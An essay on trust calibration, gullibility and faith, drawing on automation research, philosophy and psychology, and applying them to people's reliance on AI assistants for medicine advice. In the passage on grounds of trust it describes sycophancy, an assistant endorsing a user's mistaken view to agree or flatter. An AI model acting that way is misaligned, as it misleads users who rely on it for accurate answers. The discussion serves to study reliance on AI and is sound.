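# Gullibility and misplaced trust: how trust calibration fails, and what follows for reliance on AI

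## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how trustworthy the source is. The idea comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic equipment, and researchers now apply it to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Calibration fails when people follow sources that are wrong or reject sources that are right. People sometimes follow wrong sources out of gullibility, because they overlook visible warning signs, or out of faith, because they don't wait for evidence.

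A woman who knows no pharmacology and takes tablets for her blood pressure might ask an AI assistant whether she can add a painkiller for a sore knee. The assistant replies within seconds, clearly and courteously, that she can for a few days. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, a review of AI guidance on medicines, counts as a strength these systems' ability to explain drug interactions in plain language to patients with little medical knowledge. Those patients are also the ones who cannot check what they read.

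Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to take a painkiller. Her trust in the assistant is an attitude, which Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions much later work adopts, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Her reliance is what she does, in this case whether she takes the painkiller. The assistant's trustworthiness is how competent, honest and well-disposed it is for this task, which doesn't depend on whether she asks.

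Any of these can occur without the others. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The woman may act on an answer she half believes if her knee hurts and the pharmacy is shut. A sound interaction checker that nobody opens is trustworthy but neither trusted nor relied on.

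Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. They still separate trust from behaviour, because an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Lee and See define trust as an attitude because workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect what people intend and do, and a definition that combined trust with action would attribute those effects to trust. Their definition is more useful for research on AI. A questionnaire can measure trust and a log of accepted answers can measure reliance, but neither shows whether the system was trustworthy.

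Finding that out takes separate work. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to GPT-5, in the version that OpenAI offered in September 2025, and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared the results with the interaction checker of UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians. Of the model's 726 alerts, 349 concerned drug pairs for which UpToDate lists no interaction, and only 80 concerned pairs that UpToDate places in its two most serious classes. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate calls major. UpToDate is not a final authority, the patients were taking about eight drugs each, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The results don't give an error rate for the woman with the sore knee,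 but they do show that an unreliable adviser can be too cautious rather than reckless. Judged by UpToDate, the model mostly raised false alarms, and a doctor who followed it would have withheld or changed medicines without need.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. On a graph of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal.

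A user's trust can match an assistant's average accuracy and still be wrong for each kind of question she asks. Suppose an assistant is right about 90 per cent of common drug pairs and 60 per cent of rare ones, and that two-thirds of her questions concern common pairs. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time (2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.80). If she expects 80 per cent accuracy on every question, she is perfectly calibrated across all her questions, but she trusts the assistant too little on common pairs and too much on rare ones, where she may most need help.

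Lee and See therefore add two refinements. The first, resolution, is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. For example, if an assistant's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent but a user's confidence in it rises only from 78 to 82 per cent, she has noticed the improvement but greatly underestimated its size.

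Trust is specific when it attaches to the right part of a system at the right moment. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function according to how well it works, rather than having one level of trust for the whole product. This matters when a system's skill is uneven. According to *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, preliminary research found that ChatGPT can often recognise and explain basic drug interactions, but that its reliability varies with the clinical setting, the class of drug and the complexity of the case. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. This is difficult for users of AI assistants because providers can change a model without changing its name. Ceylan and colleagues, working through OpenAI's interface for developers, could not verify that the underlying version stayed the same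 during their two weeks of queries, and a patient using an assistant on a phone has even less information to check.

Caution about stakes is easily mistaken for specificity. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people in Germany, Switzerland and neighbouring countries about ChatGPT's errors, and about one in nine described adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When the answer had to be correct, his trust fell to 70 or 80 per cent. Ryser and colleagues read such replies as calibration, but the assistant does not become less accurate when more depends on the answer. The respondent has sensibly changed how sure he must be before he acts, which is a matter of reliance. Another respondent, on seeing an example of a fabricated answer, reported feeling insecure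 about every answer AI had ever given her. Her trust shifted a great deal but with hardly any specificity, because one bad answer lowered her opinion of all the rest, including those where the AI only had to shorten or summarise a text.

### The four outcomes of advice

Even a perfectly calibrated user, who knows that an assistant gets nine in ten questions of a certain kind right, can't tell from that alone whether the answer in front of her is right. Telling right answers from wrong ones case by case is a separate ability, called discrimination, and the outcome of following or rejecting a particular piece of advice depends on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, start from the same difficulty, that AI advice is typically imperfect and somebody has to decide each time whether to follow it. There are four possible results, because the advice can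 be right or wrong and the person can follow or reject it.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct reliance on the AI | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Appropriate reliance is the top-left and bottom-right cells. The older literature on automation calls the two errors misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. In the drug case, overreliance might mean taking a harmful combination because the assistant called it safe, or giving up a needed medicine because of a false alarm.

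The overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise without any improvement in judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data, found that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was right, participants followed it 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. But the effect on following did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Anything that makes people more compliant will lead them to follow correct advice more often, and if the adviser is usually right, the overall rate will rise.

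The table also classifies people's reliance by how things turned out, which can be harsh. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the ideal strictly: for human and machine to complement each other, the human must follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. Nobody can do that reliably without some independent way of knowing the answer, and a person who had one would often not need the advice. The woman with the sore knee may act reasonably, given what she can see, and still land in the top-right cell, so overreliance does not by itself show that someone was careless.

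### Grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier explanations of why people trust others and found that three perceived qualities cover most of them. Ability, or competence, is skill within a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and honesty is the part of it that matters most for advice. Benevolence, or goodwill, is wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit in it. Mayer and colleagues note in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar trio.

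A person can have some of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A manager of known integrity may not know enough to be useful. One with both integrity and outstanding ability may feel no particular attachment to the employee, and may use what he confides about his mistakes to benefit the company at his expense. A kind manager without ability can do real damage by telling the wrong people the wrong things. The same applies to advice on medicines. A devoted aunt may mean well but know no pharmacology, while a manufacturer's sales representative may know the product thoroughly but have reasons to leave things out.

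Mayer and colleagues' model of trust needs some adjustment before it can apply to machines. Their definition covers only parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, and it is doubtful whether a program can wish anybody well. Lee and See replace ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended). For an AI assistant, asking about purpose includes asking about the company that trained it and what that company gains from its use.

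A system, too, can have one of these and lack another. An assistant that answers a neutral question correctly may still endorse a mistaken view when the user states it first. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. A test of competence that uses only neutral questions will not detect it.

Some grounds also support more stable trust than others. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. The woman in the example bases her trust only on past answers, most of which she never checked.

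### Language models and why their errors are hard to see

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give helpful replies. It composes an answer piece by piece from patterns it acquired in training, though many assistants can also search the web or consult a database. The same process produces right and wrong answers in the same style of prose. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* describes the resulting errors, known as hallucinations, as fluent content that looks reasonable and genuine but is factually wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, a position paper that draws together earlier findings, argue that users therefore come to treat polish as a sign of reliability.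 They also argue that because one model can draft a letter, write code and explain a prescription, it creates an illusion of universal competence that hides how uneven its skill is. They cite research in which people struggled to predict a model's performance in one domain from its successes and failures in another. If a pharmacist explains a rare interaction well, it is fair to assume that she knows the common ones, but that inference is much weaker for a language model.

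*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows that lay readers have little to help them judge whether a medical answer is accurate. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions from a telemedicine site and had a language model answer each. Four physicians rated the answers, and 44 per cent fell into the low-accuracy group. Lay readers then saw a mixture of the model's answers and doctors' replies from the site. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 4.56 for the inaccurate answers, 4.53 for the accurate ones and 4.32 for the doctors' replies, so ease of understanding gave no clue to accuracy. They judged the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they were inclined to follow them. When asked whether a doctor or a machine had written a reply, they were right about half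 the time, and their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The model is several generations old, so its error rate is out of date, and the doctors' replies averaged only 47 words, which made them easier to match.

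## Faith, trust and gullibility told apart

Gullibility is a tendency to be taken in despite available signs that a source is untrustworthy. A reader who accepts a wrong medical answer is therefore not gullible if nothing about the answer could have warned her. People easily confuse gullibility with trust and faith because any of the three can lead someone to tell a secret, sign a contract or hand over savings without proof that it is safe.

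### A distinction from psychoanalysis

The psychoanalysts Isaacs, Alexander and Haggard tried to separate the three concepts in *Faith, Trust and Gullibility* (1963), and two of them later wrote *The Psychology of the Fool* (1968). Later psychoanalytic writers credit the 1963 paper with the claim that immaturity leaves a person unable to tell faith from trust. One commentator observed that, if this is right, a great many people must be immature.

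Erik Erikson's theory helps explain why analysts look to childhood. Erikson held that an infant's first task, in roughly the first two years, is to acquire basic trust, a general confidence that other people will provide what it needs. In his view, a child who succeeds becomes secure and optimistic, and one who fails becomes insecure and mistrustful. Infants acquire basic trust before they can weigh evidence about particular people. An adult who trusted a stranger selling investments in the same way would be trusting someone who had done nothing to earn it.

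Neri (2005), in *What is the function of faith and trust in psychoanalysis?*, distinguishes faith from trust by how each begins. Trust grows out of a lasting, reliable and affectionate relationship in which the other person explains what is happening and repeatedly gives evidence of sincerity. Faith needs no such relationship or verification and can arise at any moment. Neri then offers a second reading that weakens the contrast, in which faith may be what remains after others have met a person's needs so often that she no longer asks for confirmation. Faith in this sense is close to Erikson's basic trust. Neri also grants that faith has a bad name partly because quack healers and swindlers exploit it, along with credulity and suggestibility.

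All of this is clinical theory rather than experimental research. Neri's evidence includes a patient's dream about three children, two of them dead, which he reads as a sign of her gratitude to him, though he allows that many other interpretations are possible. Such observations can suggest a distinction, but they can't show that immature people confuse faith with trust more often than mature people do. Testing that claim would require measuring immaturity separately from the confusion it supposedly causes.

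### Faith as a commitment

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, defines faith more exactly, in terms of a claim and an act. A person's act expresses faith that a claim is true if the act is a risk on the claim and she prefers to commit to it before examining further evidence rather than decide afterwards. An act is a risk on a claim when it is the best choice if the claim is true but worse than some alternative if the claim is false. For example, telling a friend a secret is a risk on his discretion, because the teller would have done better to keep quiet if the friend gossips.

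Buchak imagines two women, Ann and Erin, who are each 90 per cent sure that Dan can keep a secret and who have the same amount at stake. Ann tells him her secret without looking for more evidence. Erin first asks a third party about Dan, and on that person's advice she tells him too. Only Ann has acted on faith, because Erin waited for more evidence before deciding. Erin may well trust Dan, though, since she expects him to keep quiet and will suffer if he doesn't.

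Someone who has faith in this sense can still look for evidence. A churchgoer can study the historical evidence for the resurrection to persuade other people, as long as his own churchgoing doesn't depend on what he finds. A person can also have faith in something for one purpose but not for another. Someone may have faith that her car will start when she is driving to work, but still double-check the engine when she has to carry a donated organ to a hospital.

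Buchak rejects several versions of the more familiar idea that faith means believing something more firmly than the evidence warrants. In one version, a person with faith starts out certain and interprets everything she learns afterwards in that light. But then her act would not feel risky to her, as acts of faith usually do. There would also be no way to distinguish well-placed faith from misplaced faith. If a friend has given away every secret so far, most people would say that faith in him to keep the next one is misplaced. A person who starts out certain may simply be credulous, and Buchak concludes that credulity is different from faith.

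Neri and Buchak disagree less than they seem to about how faith feels, because their examples differ. Neri finds faith more reassuring than trust, because trust draws a person into a relationship that she can't fully control, while faith lets her stay more alone. Neri's patients needed to recover faith in the goodness of life, which no single event could disprove. Buchak, who writes mostly about claims that can turn out to be false within the week, says that anyone who takes a leap of faith knows it may end badly.

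### When faith is rational

Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, adds the requirement that a faithful person would carry on with the act even if she received some evidence against the claim. In her main example, Mary is setting up a business and needs a partner. Mary has worked with Andy for a long time and has abundant evidence that he is upstanding, but he is under investigation for fraud and the investigators will soon report. She can choose Andy now, wait for the report, or choose Bob, the safe option. A partnership with Andy is worth 9 units to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while one with Bob is worth 7 in either case.

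Refusing a free report seems foolish. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for anyone who maximises expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), looking at free evidence before deciding is never worse in expectation, and is better if some possible finding would change the decision. On the standard theory of choice, then, a person can have reason to prefer not to look only if looking has a drawback. For example, a prospective spouse may have issued an ultimatum, or injured patients may die while the driver tests the van.

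Buchak argues that there is a second reason, which applies even when waiting is free. It depends on her own, more controversial theory of choice, in which a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Mary thinks it 90 per cent likely that Andy is innocent. She puts the chance of a guilty verdict at 12 per cent, and such a verdict would lower her confidence in him only to 83 per cent, because she has so much other evidence about his character. To represent her caution, Buchak starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The options then have these values:

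- Choosing Andy now: −1 + 0.90² × 10 = 7.10
- Waiting for the report: −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.80² × 2 ≈ 7.05
- Choosing Bob: 7

Waiting is slightly worse than choosing Andy at once because the report may be misleading. A guilty verdict would frighten Mary into choosing Bob, since her confidence in Andy's innocence would fall to 83 per cent and the value of choosing him to about 5.9. Yet by her own estimates, in five out of six such cases Andy would be innocent and she would have given up the better partnership.

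The margin is small, and it depends on Mary's caution. If she went by expected value alone, choosing Andy would be worth 8 to her now and about 7.3 even after a guilty verdict, so she would choose him either way and the report would make no difference. The result also depends on the report being weak evidence. If the report had only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, whether Andy was innocent or guilty, waiting would be worth about 8.4 by Buchak's formula, far more than choosing Andy at once.

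Buchak therefore sets three conditions. Mary should have faith in Andy if she is already fairly confident that he is innocent, if a guilty verdict would not be conclusive, and if either delay would be harmful or she is averse to risk. The first two conditions are easier to meet when she has known him for a long time. If she finds conclusive evidence of his guilt, she should break the commitment.

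Keeping the commitment is harder to justify once a guilty verdict has arrived. At that point Mary would rather have Bob, and her earlier and later selves disagree. Buchak argues that neither self is in a better position to decide, because which one is right depends on whether the verdict is misleading, and Mary can't know that. Buchak favors keeping the commitment because of the value of long and risky projects such as a marriage, a religious vocation or a graduate degree. Over enough years, some misleading evidence against any of them is almost bound to turn up, and a person who decided afresh every time would be unlikely to see the project through. Public vows help because they make it harder to back out.

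Mary can keep the partnership without deceiving herself. She lowers her confidence to 83 per cent, as the evidence requires, but stays. Buchak concedes that this creates a tension between what Mary believes and what she does, and claims only that it is permissible. Someone can therefore act on faith and still be well calibrated, because her estimate of the other person can be accurate even if she doesn't change her behaviour each time the estimate changes.

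Other philosophers dispute parts of this. Dormandy's *Evidence-Seeking as an Expression of Faith* offers a counterexample, inspired by the book of Job, in which great faith leads someone to seek evidence in order to decide whether to worship God. In an everyday case, a woman might press an accused friend for an explanation because she expects him to have a good one. Under Buchak's definition, her question would show a lack of faith if her decision to stand by him depended on the answer, which seems too strict.

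Malcolm (2019) argues in *The Moral and Evidential Requirements of Faith* that moral demands to have faith can justify keeping it despite counter-evidence. Buchak is wary of the related idea that lacking faith in someone is a harm in itself. She suggests that when a husband's doubts hurt his wife, it is usually because he thinks worse of her than the evidence supports or cares too little about the marriage. Accounts also differ on whether faith requires anything like belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* describes a view in which faith is an attitude that includes something like belief, such as thinking the claim is likely to be true, while Buchak's definition is based on a readiness to act. It is reasonable to combine the two and treat faith as trust that a person gives without waiting for evidence and tends to keep despite counter-evidence.

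### Three people who hand over money

Three people each part with £5,000. The first lends it to a friend who has repaid every earlier loan. The second lends it to an old friend whose employer has accused him of theft, and she doesn't wait for the result of the inquiry. The third takes a call from a man who claims to work in his bank's fraud department. The caller warns him that criminals are emptying his account and persuades him to move the money at once to a "safe" account, which belongs to the caller.

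The first lender trusts her friend. She has grounds for expecting him to repay her, and she would change her mind if she heard that he had stopped paying other people back. Even if she makes no enquiries, her loan is an act of faith in Buchak's sense only if she would rather commit herself than hear what enquiries would reveal. If she is indifferent because nothing she could learn in an afternoon would change her decision, Buchak is unsure whether to call it faith.

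The second lender has faith, and Buchak's conditions help to show whether it is well placed. The answer depends partly on how long she has known the accused man, how reliable the employer's inquiry is likely to be, and whether he needs the money before the inquiry ends. Her faith is misplaced if he has stolen from her before, and she should give it up if the inquiry produces a recording of him emptying the till.

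The man on the telephone is a harder case for the theory, because he may meet all of Buchak's conditions as far as he can tell. He is confident that the caller is genuine, and delay appears very expensive. If the caller has warned him that dishonest staff at his branch may try to stop the transfer, a cashier's objection will look to him like weak evidence. A competent swindler tries to create these impressions. Buchak's test can't rule out such a case, because it assesses only whether a person's choices are consistent with her own beliefs and values. Buchak deliberately leaves aside whether those beliefs are reasonable.

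Mary's confidence comes from years of working beside Andy, which he could hardly have staged, while the man's comes from a few minutes' talk with the person whose honesty is in question. He could also have taken a few minutes to ring the bank on the number printed on his card. The pressure to hurry, the warning against bank staff and the unfamiliar account were all signs of fraud. If he tends to overlook signs like these, he is gullible.

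One loss doesn't prove such a tendency, though. The caller might have displayed the bank's real number and recited the man's recent purchases, and a careful person can fall for a good enough imitation.

### Is gullibility just too much trust?

One natural explanation of why people fall for swindlers is that they trust too much. It treats trust as a single scale, with cynics at one end and dupes at the other, so the remedy for gullibility is to trust less. This is partly right, because people who accept more offers give more swindlers a chance, and those who refuse every offer avoid the crooked ones too.

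But the number of times a person is cheated depends on whom she trusts as well as how many people she trusts. Suppose that 10 out of 100 sellers are dishonest. One shopper buys from 95 sellers and avoids five, all of them dishonest. Another picks 50 sellers at random, so on average five are dishonest. Both shoppers are cheated five times, on average in the second case, but the first makes 90 good purchases and the second makes about 45. The first shopper trusts almost twice as many sellers and is also better at judging who is honest.

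The psychologist Julian Rotter made a similar argument from research in *Interpersonal Trust, Trustworthiness, and Gullibility* (1980). His Interpersonal Trust Scale has 25 statements about how far people in general, and groups such as politicians and salesmen, will keep their word. He defined trust as believing others in the absence of clear reasons not to, and gullibility as believing them when most people in one's social group would think it naive or foolish. Whether trusting people are also gullible is then an empirical question, and after reviewing studies that used the scale, he concluded that they are not. In one study, members of fraternities and sororities who knew each other well did not pick out the high scorers as especially gullible. On this view, a trusting person presumes that others are honest (later called a truth default) until there is reason not to.

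Rotter allowed that crooks may fool trusting people more often, but suggested that distrustful people make about as many mistakes by doubting those who are honest. Those mistakes are less visible, because a person who refuses to lend to an honest borrower seldom learns that he would have repaid her. Much of the evidence comes from American college students, and a scale that measures trust in people in general doesn't show much about how anyone behaves with a skilled deceiver. The opinions of fraternity friends also depend on what those friends happened to see.

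*Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (1999), by the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi with Kikuchi and Kosugi, reports a more direct test from Japan. Participants read about a person who could behave honestly or dishonestly, and estimated what that person would do. The researchers varied how much favourable or unfavourable information they received. People who scored high on general trust expected more honesty when they knew nothing about the person, but they responded more strongly than low scorers to signs that the person might be untrustworthy. If gullibility were only a high level of trust, they should have responded less strongly.

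Yamagishi and colleagues also report an experiment in which people talked in a group and then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or gain at the other's expense. Afterwards the players guessed what the others had done, and those with high general trust guessed more accurately. Yamagishi's explanation is that trust and social skill support each other. People who read others well can risk dealing with strangers, which gives them more practice. Those who read others badly protect themselves by trusting nobody, so they learn little about whom they could have trusted.

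This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't establish it. They compare people who already differ in trust, so they can't show whether skill produces trust, trust produces skill, or something else produces both. The written descriptions also stated the warning signs plainly, whereas a victim of fraud usually has to notice them while the other person is trying to hide them.

*Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010) reports a study in which business students were filmed in mock job interviews. Half told the truth throughout, and the other half told at least three significant lies to make themselves more attractive to the employer. Viewers who had earlier completed a measure of general trust then watched the recordings and judged who was honest. Those with higher trust were better at detecting the liars and more inclined to hire the honest candidates. In a separate study, most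 people said they would choose a distrustful interviewer to catch liars, contrary to what the viewing study found.

That result needs caution because the students lied on the researchers' instructions and the viewers lost nothing by believing them. It also fits poorly with a much larger body of evidence. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) combined the results of many lie-detection experiments and found that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, although they do differ in how readily they take others to be truthful. If nearly everyone is about equally poor at the task, trusting people can't have much of an advantage. It is wiser to conclude that general trust does not make people worse judges, rather than that it makes them good ones.

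The studies also concern trust in people in general. The man on the telephone trusted the caller too much, as every fraud victim trusts someone too much, but that is no reason to think he would have been safer if he had trusted people less in general. A suspicious man might have believed the caller more readily, because the caller claimed that the bank's own staff were thieves.

### Measuring gullibility

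If gullibility is different from high trust, it needs its own measure. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I Should Have Known Better*, define gullibility as a propensity to accept a false premise when there are cues of untrustworthiness, and they built a questionnaire, the Gullibility Scale, around that definition. People rate how far they agree with 12 statements about themselves. The statements fall into two factors, which are groups where people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. The first factor is persuadability, or how easily others talk a person into things. The second is insensitivity to cues of untrustworthiness, or how slow a person is to notice that someone is trying to trick them.

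The two factors describe different ways of being taken in. One woman may sense that a salesman is lying and sign anyway because she finds it painful to refuse him. Another may be able to refuse but see no reason to. A list of warning signs would help the second woman but do little for the first, who needs a way to say no.

To validate the scale, Teunisse and colleagues compared scam victims with members of a sceptics' society, a club for people who investigate dubious claims. The victims scored higher. The comparison is useful but easy to pass, because one would expect these two groups to score near opposite ends of the scale. It also can't show whether the victims would have scored high before they were scammed. Losing money to a fraudster gives people a strong reason to agree that they are easily fooled, even if they previously thought themselves shrewd. Members of a sceptics' society have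 a reason to disagree, since they have a reputation for shrewdness to keep up, at least in their own eyes.

In a later study, *Gotcha!*, George, Teunisse and Case (2020) gave the scale to 219 students and tested them about six weeks afterwards with a phishing email, a fraudulent message that imitates a genuine one. Students who fell for the email had scored higher on the scale than those who didn't. Because they had completed the scale first, being fooled by the email couldn't have affected their answers. The outcome was also a response to an actual message, so it didn't depend on how they saw themselves.

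Even so, a phishing email tests only one kind of deception. It has no voice or face and takes a moment to answer, whereas an investment fraud may involve months of friendly conversation. The participants were all students, who are younger than many victims of financial fraud and have less money to lose. Two groups with different average scores can also overlap a great deal, so many low scorers may respond to the message and many high scorers may delete it.

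Self-report creates another problem, which delay can't solve. People who don't notice when others deceive them won't remember it, and may sincerely rate themselves as hard to fool. The scale depends on people having discovered at least some of their mistakes, so it probably works least well for those who have never found out that someone took advantage of them.

### Trait or situation

The scale treats gullibility as a trait that stays with a person across situations. The psychologist Stephen Greenspan gives more weight to the situation. In *Annals of Gullibility* (2009), he explains a gullible act as the combined result of four factors: the situation and the social pressure in it, what the person knows and how well she thinks about it, her personality, and her emotional state at the time. How much each factor contributes can vary from case to case. Greenspan also distinguishes credulity,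 which is believing something too easily, from gullibility, which involves acting on that belief, much as reliance goes beyond trust.

Greenspan had put part of his retirement savings into a fund that invested with Bernard Madoff, the financier whose enormous fraud came to light in December 2008, just as Greenspan's book was appearing. He later applied his four factors to himself. The situation was that people he trusted had invested in the fund or recommended it. He knew little about finance and had not tried to learn. He described himself as a trusting person who finds it hard to say no. The prospect of a safe and steady return also attracted him.

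His example counts against the idea that gullibility is only a trait, or only a lack of knowledge about deception. Few people had thought harder about how others are fooled, but he lacked knowledge of investment funds, so he relied on people who seemed to have it. Relying on such people is usually sensible, but it failed here because they were mistaken too.

Greenspan's account is better at explaining a fraud afterwards than at predicting the next one. Its four factors are so broad that one can nearly always find a contribution from each after a fraud. The account doesn't specify how much weight each factor should have, or which combination would have saved the victim. The Gullibility Scale does little to explain why a particular person responded to a particular message, but it makes a testable prediction, which held in the phishing test.

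Both views can be right, because whether someone is deceived depends on the person and the situation. The students' questionnaire scores partly predicted a response six weeks later, so something in the person is fairly stable. But even a highly gullible student is safe until somebody tries to deceive her, and a careful one may click on a fake delivery notice because she is expecting a parcel that morning.

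## Whether people believe what they are told by default

Researchers disagree about whether people believe what they are told by default. Daniel Gilbert holds that people accept every statement they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. If so, misplaced trust comes largely from distraction. Timothy Levine makes a weaker claim, that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, in which case misplaced trust comes from a lack of warning signs. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues think people constantly check what they hear, mostly without noticing. On their view, misplaced trust comes from checks made with too little information.

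### Gilbert's claim that understanding is believing

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) starts from a disagreement between the seventeenth-century philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether it is true. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea as part of understanding it, and have to undo that acceptance to reject it.

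Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library of several million books, only a few of them fiction. The librarians could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, or they could tag only the novels. Tagging only the novels saves much work, but a new novel looks like a work of fact until somebody reads and tags it. On Spinoza's view, the mind tags only what it has found to be false. An idea a person has merely understood therefore looks the same in memory as one she has found to be true, and marking it false takes extra time and attention. An interruption at that moment would leave her believing false statements but would not affect her memory for true ones. On Descartes's view, an interruption would affect true and false statements equally.

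To test this, the researchers invited 35 students to learn some words of Hopi, a Native American language, though the words were really nonsense. A computer showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, and followed most of them with the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end she had to identify which sentences had been true and which false. Without the tone, students correctly identified 55 per cent of both the true and the false sentences. With the tone, they identified 58 per cent of the true sentences but only 35 per cent of the false ones.

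Two of Gilbert and colleagues' results suggest that students weren't simply guessing "true" whenever they were unsure. When students mistook sentences they had never seen for old ones, they called them false more often than true. They also answered no more slowly about interrupted sentences, although they should have been slower if they were less certain. But Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that somebody had asserted the Hopi sentences, and a person who doesn't care about a subject may reasonably guess that an assertion is true. Nobody had asserted the unseen sentences, so students' guesses about them don't settle the matter. The experiment was also small, as each student saw only two false sentences with an interruption.

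A second experiment tested whether people could protect themselves by expecting a falsehood. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, just before or just after each face, whether the man's happiness was genuine. Interrupting the women cut their correct identification of false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent but had no reliable effect on their identification of genuine ones. The women did no better when they learned beforehand that a smile was false than when they learned it afterwards, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to start from disbelief even when they want to. But only 18 women took part, and each saw just one interrupted false face with the label first and one with the label second, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from learning beforehand.

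These experiments measured what people remembered, whereas *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) measured what people decided. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the print showed which statements were false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Those who could concentrate recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime worse and about six when they made it milder. For those who had to do another task at the same time, the figures were about eleven and six years. The false statements affected the distracted readers' recommendations even though the print colour identified those statements as false.

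### Falsehoods that people reject at once

A person who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still has no idea what a twyrin is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this explained Gilbert's results. By contrast, someone who learns that George doesn't own a television can remember something about him, perhaps that he is unusual or bookish, without having to remember the sentence "George owns a television" and that it is false.

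Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students photographs of people with statements marked as true or false, and interrupted them after some of the photographs. Interruption made students misremember some false statements as true, as Gilbert had found. These were statements that reveal little about a person if they are false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Interruption did not make students any worse at remembering that a statement was false if its being false revealed a good deal, as with the claim that a person's family loves him.

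In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a person and then had to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when they are already thinking of the idea. After reading that a man thinks things turn out for the best, a student who believes it should be quick to recognise "optimist". Students recognised such words in 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was labelled "true", 721 when it was labelled "false", and 698 when they didn't yet know whether it was true. The time for unlabelled statements was therefore much closer to the time for false ones. If understanding a statement meant believing it, students should have been as quick after an unlabelled statement as after a true one.

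A defender of Gilbert could reply that students in the first experiment briefly accepted the informative falsehoods, then rejected them before the tone sounded, by which time the statement and its label had been on the screen together for four seconds. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any quick rejection could have followed an even quicker acceptance. It also doesn't explain the second experiment, in which students had no label to prompt them to reject the unlabelled statements.

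Gilbert's experiments used invented languages and animals, so participants had no relevant knowledge to draw on. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, used assertions on which people already had relevant beliefs. Their participants rejected false assertions efficiently even while doing a second task. In a further experiment, participants had to answer "yes" or "no" in a task unrelated to the meaning of what they read. Reading something false interfered with answering "yes", which suggests that participants had rejected the statement without being asked to judge it.

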